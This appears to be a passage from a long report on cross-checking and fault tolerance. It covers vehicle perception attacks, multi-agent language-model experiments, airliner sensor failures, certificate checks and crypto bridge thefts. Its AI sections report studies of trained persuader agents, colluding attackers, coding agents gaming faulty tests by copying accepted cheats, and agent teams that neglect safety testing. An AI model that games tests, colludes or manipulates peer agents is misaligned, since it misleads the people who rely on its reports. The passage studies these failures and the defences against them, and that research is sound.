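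Li and colleagues had also tried using the previous frame as the reference in ROBOSAC. This raised the speed from 14 to 19 frames per second but lowered the share of frames in which ROBOSAC found clean teammates from 98% to 85%.

### What simulation and recorded data cannot show

Most of these experiments used simulated traffic. Real recordings contain more sensor noise, which affects both attacks and defences. In simulated traffic, the attack by Zhang and colleagues made another car's predicted path come within three metres of the victim in 19 to 50% of cases, depending on the network and on what the attacker knew. In recordings of real traffic, the figure was 7 to 11%. PoseGuard also caught fewer attacks in the real recordings, so simulated results for attacks and defences can't be assumed to hold on real roads.

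As with attacks on a single car's sensors, recordings can't show how traffic would react. The victim did react in CARLA, but all 22 runs used one simulated town and openly available research software. The study of two-faced objects came closest to a physical test, using full-size prototypes and a real lidar, but all the vehicles were parked.

Average precision, the usual measure of success, can also mislead because it gives a distant parked car the same weight as an oncoming one. A defence can therefore score well and still miss the oncoming car. Wan and colleagues likewise found that the field's measures are poorly matched to its aims.

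Time also limits how many draws ROBOSAC can make. Its test data arrived at five frames per second, which left time for about seven draws per frame on a fast graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues put the usual rate at 10 to 20 frames per second. At the timings Li and colleagues reported, the same processor would manage about three draws per frame at 10 frames per second and one at 20. With one attacker among five teammates, a single draw of three teammates has only a 40% chance of excluding the attacker.

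The researchers chose the number of attackers in every test, and a simulation of lidar and traffic cannot show how many attackers a car would meet on a real road.

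## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents often discuss a question before they vote, and the discussion can change their answers. Suppose three honest agents have the right answer and two attackers give the same wrong one. If they vote at once, the right answer wins three to two. If they talk first and the attackers persuade one honest agent, the wrong answer wins three to two, although the number of attackers hasn't changed. A fault bound counts only the members an attacker controls, so it can't account for honest members the attacker persuades.

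### Groups that fail to agree without an attacker

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language-model agents can agree at all. Each agent received a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a short explanation for the others to read, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, so a simple program could solve the task by making every agent choose the lowest.

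Only 41.6% of 600 games without an attacker ended with every agent on the same valid number. Groups running the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 succeeded in 67.4% of games, and groups running the 8-billion-parameter version in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Warning agents that attackers might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time it took to agree, even though every agent was honest.

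Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents running the larger model, and ran 25 games for each number of attackers. Even one attacker sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most of the failed games ran out of time. But the attackers were instructed to prevent agreement, so the games don't measure how often attackers trying to plant a false number would succeed.

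With up to three attackers, these groups were large enough to satisfy the 3f + 1 rule. The attackers also had to send everyone the same message, which made them weaker than Byzantine members. The proofs show that a suitable method exists for a group of this size, but they don't show that agents will find one by talking, so the failures don't contradict them. The stopping rule also made agreement harder, because ending the game required votes from two thirds of the group. With four attackers, that meant eight votes, so if the attackers refused to stop, a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

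### Trimming the numbers that agents see

Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Some attackers pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down, to split the group. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven attackers, but the groups often failed to agree when there were only two. When a program trimmed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, agreement returned to about 100% over 30 trials.

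A designer seldom knows how many attackers there are. Anand and Pappas therefore also tried trimming six proposals from each end regardless of the true number, with ten trials for each combination:

| Attackers | Agreement without trimming | Agreement with six trimmed from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Trimming helped even when nobody was attacking, probably because it left each agent with a narrower range of numbers to choose from. With only ten trials, the true rate behind the 60% could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, but the difference between the two columns is still too large to be chance. Unlike Berdoz and colleagues, Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as success, even one that no honest agent had started with.

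Their attackers made extreme proposals and did not know about the trimming. How well trimming works depends heavily on the attacker's skill. In a similar number game in *Persuasion from Within*, trimming raised the rate of agreement among three honest agents from 30% to 66% when an insider proposed random numbers, but only from 14% to 23% when the insider was trained.

### One persuasive member

A program can discard the highest and lowest values in a set of numbers, but it can't filter arguments that way. *Persuasion from Within* also tested debates, in which three honest agents and one insider discussed multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects. The honest agents ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its answer. Each condition had 1,200 debates, three on each of 400 questions.

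The honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% of the time with the insider. These figures exclude the insider's own answers, so the whole drop came from persuasion. The insider would have had no effect if the honest agents had voted before reading anyone's arguments.

The insider ran a 4-billion-parameter model, smaller than those of the agents it misled. Before its training in persuasion, the same model lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. The trained insider did similar damage on four sets of questions it had not trained on. In the number game, it also worked against most other models but failed against Gemma-3-12B.

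The researchers then tested four defences:

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Weighting agents by confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Each agent scores and filters the others' answers | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Trimming, adapted to debate | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The first three methods filter messages without changing the agents. They recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, because a filter has little basis for rejecting a fluent, well-formed argument. For adversarial training, the researchers collected situations in which the insider had attacked the honest agents, then trained the agents to prefer replies that matched those they would have given without an attack.

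Accuracy without an attack rose slightly after this training, so there was no sign that it made agents reject good corrections. That was a risk because the training rewards an agent for being consistent, whether or not it is right. The trained agents also scored 68.1% against another persuader from earlier research, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

However, the researchers did not retrain the insider against any of the defences. Many defences for image classifiers looked just as strong until someone designed an attack for them, so the 68.8% may not hold against an insider trained against the hardened agents. The tests also included only one insider at a time.

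Honest agents do not always give in so easily. In *MADBench* (2026), three of the five agents were attackers that gave the same wrong answer, and the attack changed the group's final answer 28.3% of the time. But at most 3.26% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the attackers succeeded mainly by outnumbering the honest agents. *MADBench* notes that more carefully designed arguments might persuade more of them, and the trained insider shows that such arguments can.

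### Voting before or after discussion

Some exposure to persuasion might be acceptable if discussion made groups much more accurate, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with a control in which each agent revised its own answer several times without seeing the other agents' answers. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% with a single answer, 58.8% after debate and 61.0% after revising alone, so the benefit evidently came from having another try. Debate lowered Ministral-3-8B's score from 24.7% to 20.7%, while revising alone raised it to 48.3%.

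*Debate or Vote* (2025) models each round of debate mathematically as a step in which agents count their neighbours' answers and then update their beliefs. According to the summary of its proof in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), if the agents are all alike, their average belief in the right answer is expected to stay the same from one round to the next.

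In a simpler model, three of five agents start with the right answer, and in each round every agent copies a randomly chosen member, possibly itself. On average three will still be right after the first round, but in a particular group it could be one or all five. Discussion makes the group more uniform but, on average, no more accurate. If one of the wrong agents never changes its answer, the others will eventually all agree with it, just as the honest thermometers drifted to 90.

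This model leaves out real agents' ability to recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* also describes a rival proof that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions, one of which is that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any false alternative.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of debate and voting in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debating group, but did not tell any agent to deceive the others. The vote was among three agents that had read the same passages but did not talk. The models included Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are much larger than those in most of these experiments. Each test used between 98 and 183 questions.

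When one agent had read the false passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than a vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. In a vote, the other agents outnumber the misinformed one, but in a discussion it can persuade them. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate was usually more accurate for two of the three models, by up to 24 points. Voting can't correct an error that most agents share, but they may notice it during discussion.

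Discussion therefore does most harm when a minority of agents is dishonest or misinformed, a situation that voting handles well. A debate also used more tokens (the word fragments that models process), between 10,000 and 50,000 per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of disagreements when it spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. In some debates there was no final vote and the last speaker's answer became the group's decision, so a misinformed agent that spoke last decided the outcome alone.

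Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. This raised the accuracy of the vote by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and it did no measurable harm when the passage was true. The warning that lowered agreement in the number game was about the other agents, while this one was about a document, which may explain why their effects differed. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, because the others had already stated their answers.

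### Letting each agent judge its neighbours

Some methods give more weight to agents that report high confidence. An attacker can exploit this by always claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, proposed that each agent judge the others' answers itself. In each round, an agent:

1. scores its own answer and every answer it has received;
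2. discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own;
3. revises its answer using the rest.

This applies trimming to text instead of numbers. F plays the same role as the fault bound, and an agent never has to rely on a score that others supplied.

One experiment tested consensus as a defence on 500 mathematics problems with seven agents: four running a stronger model, two running a weaker one, and an attacker that gave poor answers with full confidence. When all the agents could talk to one another, the majority answer among the honest agents was correct on 74.6% of the problems. With the method based on reported confidence, the figure was 47.2%, because the strong agents abandoned correct answers.

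Attackers can mislead even a powerful model, as a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol shows. Four honest agents running this model faced three attackers on competition mathematics. The honest agents solved every problem before the discussion, but after six rounds of discussion weighted by reported confidence, they were right on only 10%. With the new method they were right on 93.3%. Even that was slightly less accurate than a vote before the discussion, which the honest agents would have won four to three on every problem.

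Lee and colleagues also considered which agents should exchange messages. If filtering removes every message an agent receives, the agent learns nothing from the group, and if it cuts the links between parts of the network, those parts may settle on different answers. To prevent this, they used networks that meet a version of the robustness condition for W-MSR. These networks need fewer links than older designs for the same level of protection, which reduces the text each agent must read and the cost of running it. Accuracy was similar on three networks, with the honest majority right on 72.6 to 74.6% of the problems.

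Limiting the links between agents also limits how many of them an attacker can reach. In the number game in *Persuasion from Within*, the insider did the most damage when it could talk to every honest agent, and negligible damage when it could talk to only one.

The proof for the filtering method guarantees that no answer left after filtering has a lower score than the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It does not guarantee that the remaining answers are true, so a false argument stays if the agent scoring it rates it highly. That probably explains why this method recovered accuracy only to 36.8% against the trained insider. The attackers that Lee and colleagues used gave wrong answers from a weaker model and did not try to persuade. With seven agents, the method also needs 91 model calls over six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

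A filter can also compare the meanings of the explanations and reject any that differ too much from the rest. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found that this does not work because honest agents explain the same conclusion in such different ways. They used a model that represents each text as a direction, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. The filter's cut-off was 0.65 radians from the group's centre, but a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians away, and 90% of the subtler false explanations were accepted.

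A false report is harder to detect when the honest reports vary more. When Xu and Ounis made the agents use a stricter output format, the honest explanations varied about twenty times less, while the false ones stood out as much as before. Restricting how agents report may therefore help more than improving the filter.

### Attackers who work together

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, measured how much attackers gain by cooperating. Two of five agents were malicious, and the group voted after three rounds of discussion. In one condition, each attacker argued for a preset wrong answer alone. In the other, each read what its ally had written and either backed it up or added a new argument. The test used 400 questions from each of three collections. Averaged over the three, the groups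 gave the right answer this often:

| Model | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Average | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Cooperation made the attack stronger, but the choice of model mattered much more. The independent attackers already shared a target, so their votes supported one another without discussion. In groups running Qwen-Plus, accuracy fell further with each round of discussion, which is another reason to vote early.

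Luo and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model checks every sentence the agents write, corrects the errors it finds, and excludes agents with too many errors from the vote. Against cooperating attackers, this raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 69.6%, at about twice the cost of an undefended group. Removing the corrections lowered accuracy much more than letting suspicious agents vote, so correcting false claims during the discussion mattered more than excluding agents from the vote. But a model that can correct every false sentence may already know the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much better the group did than the checker would alone, or how well the checker would work against an attack designed to fool it.

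Cooperating attackers can also exploit the voting rules. Xu and Ounis found this weakness in their own system, which certifies a decision once enough agents have signed it. In their example, eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five say the evidence is insufficient and three say it supports the claim. Two attackers vote with the three and produce a tie, which the published rules settle in favour of "support". The honest agents' minority view then has five signatures, enough for a valid certificate. Requiring the winner to lead by at least one vote fixed the problem and hardly reduced the number of decisions the system could reach.

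A false consensus among advisers can mislead even a single decision-maker. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) simulated an AI doctor whose malicious assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment. In one example, the guideline treatment for high blood pressure was lisinopril, but the doctor prescribed hydroxyzine after four assistants claimed that new protocols favoured it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the doctor, the attack succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases over 50 questions. It never succeeded when a separate verifier compared the prescription with the guidelines.

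Both figures are less informative than they look. One version of the doctor followed a program that always accepted the advice of more than three assistants, which guaranteed its 100% failure rate. The study also counted any deviation from the reference prescription, including a different dose, as a successful attack. A doctor told to reason independently failed 98% of the time, often by naming the right drug with the wrong dose. It might have made many of these errors without malicious advice, but the study didn't test it without an attack. The verifier had the reference answers, so it was bound to be right.

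The verifier is still sensibly designed, because it did not take part in the discussion and relied on a source that the assistants could not alter. The agent that Becker and colleagues added before the vote had no such source and did not help. A real verifier would have to find the right guideline and apply it to a particular patient, and Bashir and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

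An agent can lead others astray without trying to persuade them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied programming agents that can see their teammates' work. Each agent received a problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

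The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted example was enough to raise the cheating rate, which rose from 9% to 86% with another model, GPT-4.1.

The "accepted" label gave the agents a false consensus about what the rules allowed, and they could learn from the code how to pass. Vaid separated the two effects by changing only the label. When the agents read in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Catching a bad contribution is therefore not enough if others can still read it.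 Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would work better.

Cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and the submissions carried no labels. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

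Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of the agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. In another test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In the large networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

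When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But in one experiment with no planted cheat, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. The cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

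### Teams that check less

Cross-checking works only if at least one agent checks the others' work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents cooperated, and every agent in a team ran the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's models and ran each setup about 30 times.

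In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 and 5 points for the other two.

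In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety than single agents, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A test of a model on one task, or of a single agent, is therefore a poor predictor of how safely a team of the same agents will handle another task.

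The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. In the sepsis task, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender and consistent for only one of the five models. A language model identified these behaviours from the agents' records, so the findings also depend on its judgement.

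A group chat helped some teams but not others. Reviews by fellow programmers, separate reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The most reliable remedy had two parts. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and made one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. For all five models, this brought teams in the sepsis task back to the level of single agents. The responsible agent helped by testing the complete program and fixing the problems it found, while the written requirements made the programmers more cautious. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model the researchers focused on.

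Srinivasan and colleagues did not include an attacker, but a team whose members test only their own part could easily miss a fault that an attacker had introduced into another member's.

### From test groups to deployed agents

Most of the experiments on persuasion and agreement used short conversations about questions with known answers, whereas companies now use agents that work for hours, run programs and read each other's files. The honest agents in the experiments usually ran small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may agree more easily, as the larger of the two Qwen3 models did, but the collapse of the GPT-5.6-sol group shows that a strong model can still follow bad advice.

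Many of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. A group of different models might be harder to persuade, but *Persuasion from Within* and Becker and colleagues both leave such groups to future work.

The programming teams come closest to real use, because their agents wrote files, ran tests and built on each other's work. But the researchers created the conflict by using a test that no program could pass without cheating, or two goals that no program could meet together. The high rates of cheating and neglect apply to those situations, which deployed teams may meet less often. Agents in deployed teams also have longer to influence one another, and some keep shared notes between tasks. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new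 problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not persist beyond the original conversation.

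## How cross-checking has held and failed in real use

Airliners have compared readings from duplicate sensors for decades. When the comparison fails, investigators can often recover each sensor's readings from the flight recorder. Several well-documented cases concern the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Airbus A320 family, which includes the A321, measures this angle with three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. The flight computers use the readings to push the nose down when a stall is near.

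The aircraft cases were faults, not attacks. But when two vanes freeze at the same angle, the computers receive the same readings as they would if an attacker controlled both vanes and made them agree.

### Two frozen sensors near Bilbao

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. According to the interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), the flight recorder showed that the reading from sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after take-off and the reading from sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later, while sensor 3 kept moving. Airbus concluded that the first two sensors had frozen, at an outside temperature of −35°C.

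The flight computers compared each of the three sensors' readings with the average of all three and rejected any that differed from it by more than a set threshold. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two to control the aircraft, and sensor 3 served only to help expose a fault in either of them.

This check can reject the working sensor when the other two are wrong in the same way. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so the stuck sensors are 1° away from it and the working one is 2° away. Whenever two sensors are stuck at the same wrong value, the working one is twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches the threshold first.

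The frozen readings did no harm at first, because they were plausible for a climb. But the faster the aircraft flies, the lower the angle at which the stall protection steps in. Just before 8:04, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and switched off the autopilot. By then the limit had fallen to 4.2°, and the computers calculated an angle of 4.5° from the frozen vanes, so the protection pushed the nose down. Lowering the nose would normally reduce the measured angle and end the intervention, but the frozen vanes could not register the change. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower.

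The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the co-pilot had switched off the autopilot, so the rejection did not cause the dive. Sensor 3 had no vote when the dive began. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), a commentary by former Boeing avionics supervisor Peter Lemme, nevertheless describes the event as two failed sensors outvoting a good one.

The rejection misled the people trying to find the fault. The aircraft's maintenance system reported that sensor 3, the only one working, had failed. The crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, turning off the unit that processed sensor 3's data. The crew tried this at 8:36, saw no improvement and turned it back on.

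After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote at 8:52 that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 8:59 the crew turned off the unit for sensor 2. The computers had already rejected sensor 3, so they had only one source left and switched to a mode without the stall protection. The crew, who had had to hold the stick back for nearly an hour to stay level, could now let go. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

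A frozen vane is easy to recognise from its readings over time, because the angle of attack keeps changing during flight. The computers instead compared the sensors with one another, and the two frozen ones passed that check.

### The same fault at Perpignan

Six years earlier, the same kind of fault had contributed to a fatal accident. On 27 November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board (*Information Sheet I*, from the French investigators BEA). The charter airline XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems in flight.

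Three days before, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to the BEA findings reproduced in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016). The monitoring system gave no warning of the blockage, which the BEA described as more or less simultaneous and at matching angles.

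One of the planned checks was to slow down until the stall protection activated. The frozen sensors kept reporting an angle typical of cruising flight, so the protection could not activate. The captain let the speed fall to 99 knots while he waited for it, at about 3,000 feet instead of the 14,000 that Airbus's manual specifies for such flights. Then a correct reading from sensor 3, which was still working, set off the stall warning but did not trigger the protection. The crew lost control during the recovery, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

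The frozen readings near Bilbao were too high and triggered the protection unnecessarily, while those at Perpignan were too low and kept it from working.

The crew could not detect the fault from the speed display, because the display depended on the same sensors. It marks the speeds at which the protection should act, but the computers calculated those speeds from the frozen sensors, so the marks moved down as the aircraft slowed.

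Another comparison did detect the problem. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel used. The results differed, which triggered a message to check the weight. The comparison worked because the fuel calculation did not depend on the vanes. The crew did not notice the message, and even if they had, they would still have had to work out that the weight discrepancy meant frozen sensors.

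Disagreement between sensors also did harm. After the stall, the aircraft rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. The trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, where it stayed because no one adjusted it by hand. Withdrawing automation when sources disagree relies on the pilots to take over, and these pilots had seconds to understand what had changed.

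The sensors were only one of the causes. The BEA also found that the crew had improvised the check at low altitude and had no training for such flights.

### One faulty unit that beat two good ones

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth had a fault in only one of three units, each of which processed data from its own sensors. The other two should have been able to correct it. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains that unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. The unit probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the flight computers received some other measurement as an angle of attack.

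The computers compared the angles from all three units. If they were consistent, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those deviated significantly from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single spike but failed when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. At 37,000 feet, the computers acted on false angles and commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew members were injured.

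A median of the three angles would have withstood the spikes. The A330 had enough units to tolerate one fault, but it combined their readings with a different rule that lacked the median's guarantee. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s did not reveal this flaw. Airbus later redesigned the rule so that false data from any one unit no longer affects it, as ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records.

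### How regulators and manufacturers responded

Five weeks after the Bilbao incident, Airbus and the European aviation regulator EASA introduced an emergency procedure for the A320 family. If the stall protection wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilots turn off two of the three units that process the sensor readings. They don't need to know which sensors are wrong, because the protection can't run on one unit.

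In December 2012, EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) had set out a similar procedure for blocked sensors on some aircraft of the family. The Lufthansa crew searched their handbook during the flight and found nothing that fitted their situation.

EASA also ordered changes to the sensors. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) notes that certain models from two manufacturers seemed more susceptible to bad weather than the latest one from a third, Thales. Airlines had to fit the Thales model in place of affected sensors in the captain's and first officer's positions, but could keep one of the older types in the standby position. Some aircraft may therefore carry two makes of sensor, which could make it less likely that all three freeze together. The directive does not give this as a reason, and the two sensors used to control the aircraft are still of the same make.

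Software changes proved harder to get right. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017) required new software on the larger A330 and A340 to better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The US regulator, the FAA, quotes a later European directive that mentions several such blockages reported in 2015. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary of the FAA's rule, the upgraded software had failed to detect some blockages, so airlines had to upgrade certain A330 computers again.

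The 2017 directive also describes how a false consensus can form after the system has detected a problem. When all the airspeed readings on an A330 or A340 differ significantly, the autopilot disconnects. Analysis showed that if two readings then became similar while both were still wrong, the pilots could switch the autopilot back on, and it might pitch the aircraft abruptly. Newer software prevents this by blocking the autopilot while the airspeed is unreliable.

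Lemme, writing about the Boeing 737, argues that aircraft should test each sensor without comparing it with other sensors. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree, the system can switch off the function that depends on them, but it can't easily determine which one is right. On the 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down based on one sensor, and false readings set off the events that led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing proposed making MCAS compare both sensors.

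Lemme thinks software alone could have identified both faulty sensors. The sensor on the Lion Air flight had a large constant error, detectable during the take-off run. The reading from the one on the Ethiopian Airlines flight changed so fast that a simple test should have rejected it within seconds. With such tests in place, he expects a third sensor to add little. But these tests detect large errors and sudden changes, and the Airbus vanes showed neither when they froze. Detecting that early would have required a test for readings that stay the same for too long.

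### Checking a website from several places

The web's certificate system uses cross-checking to defend against deliberate attacks. When a browser connects securely to a website, it relies on a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies and non-profit organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site. For example, an authority may ask the applicant to place a file containing a random code on the site, then fetch the file.

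An attacker can pass this check by hijacking internet traffic. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and a network can falsely announce a route to addresses that belong to someone else. If the authority's request follows the false route, the attacker answers it and receives a valid certificate for the victim's site. But a false route often attracts traffic from only part of the internet, so a request from another continent may still reach the real site.

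In 2024 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a requirement to repeat the check from several remote locations. The authority's main location must always confirm the result. The rule as adopted in 2024 phases in the remote ones:

| Starting date | Remote locations | Remote locations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | None (the authority could still issue the certificate) |
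| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

Since March 2026, the remote locations that agree must also be in at least two of the five regions covered by the internet's address registries. In the final stage, an attacker has to deceive five of the six locations, including the main one. An attacker can also block a certificate by disrupting two remote locations, but this is a much smaller problem because the site's owner can try again later.

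Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, had introduced such checks in 2020. Researchers at Princeton University worked with it to test them, using simulations and real hijacks of addresses the researchers controlled. They found that the checks stopped the great majority of attacks.

Two kinds of attack can still reach most or all of the locations. Routers use the most specific route they have, so if an attacker announces a smaller block of addresses than the owner does, almost the whole internet may follow the false route. An attacker can also intercept traffic close to the website itself, where all the routes come together. In 2023 the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, discovered that someone had been intercepting its traffic at its hosting providers in Germany. Let's Encrypt already checked from several locations, but every location received the same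 false answer, so the interceptor was able to obtain valid certificates.

### Nine validators and one company

Ronin is a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out of it through a bridge. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. In theory, the bridge could withstand an attacker who controlled any four of them.

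In March 2022 attackers withdrew cryptocurrency that the FBI valued at $620 million. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, explained that it ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission, so once the attackers were inside Sky Mavis's systems they could produce all five signatures.

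The network had already given one company a majority, so the attackers did not need to create fake members, as in a Sybil attack. The signatures were valid and the count was correct. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw funds.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. With nine validators, an attacker who controlled the same five would need three more, but any two validators could now block withdrawals. The company also set out to add validators run by other organisations, which addresses the cause more directly, because a threshold of eight would not help if one company still controlled eight validators.

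### Several approvers and one display

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea, as it had with Ronin. The funds were in a wallet that required several people, each with their own key, to approve every transaction. The attackers did not steal any of the keys.

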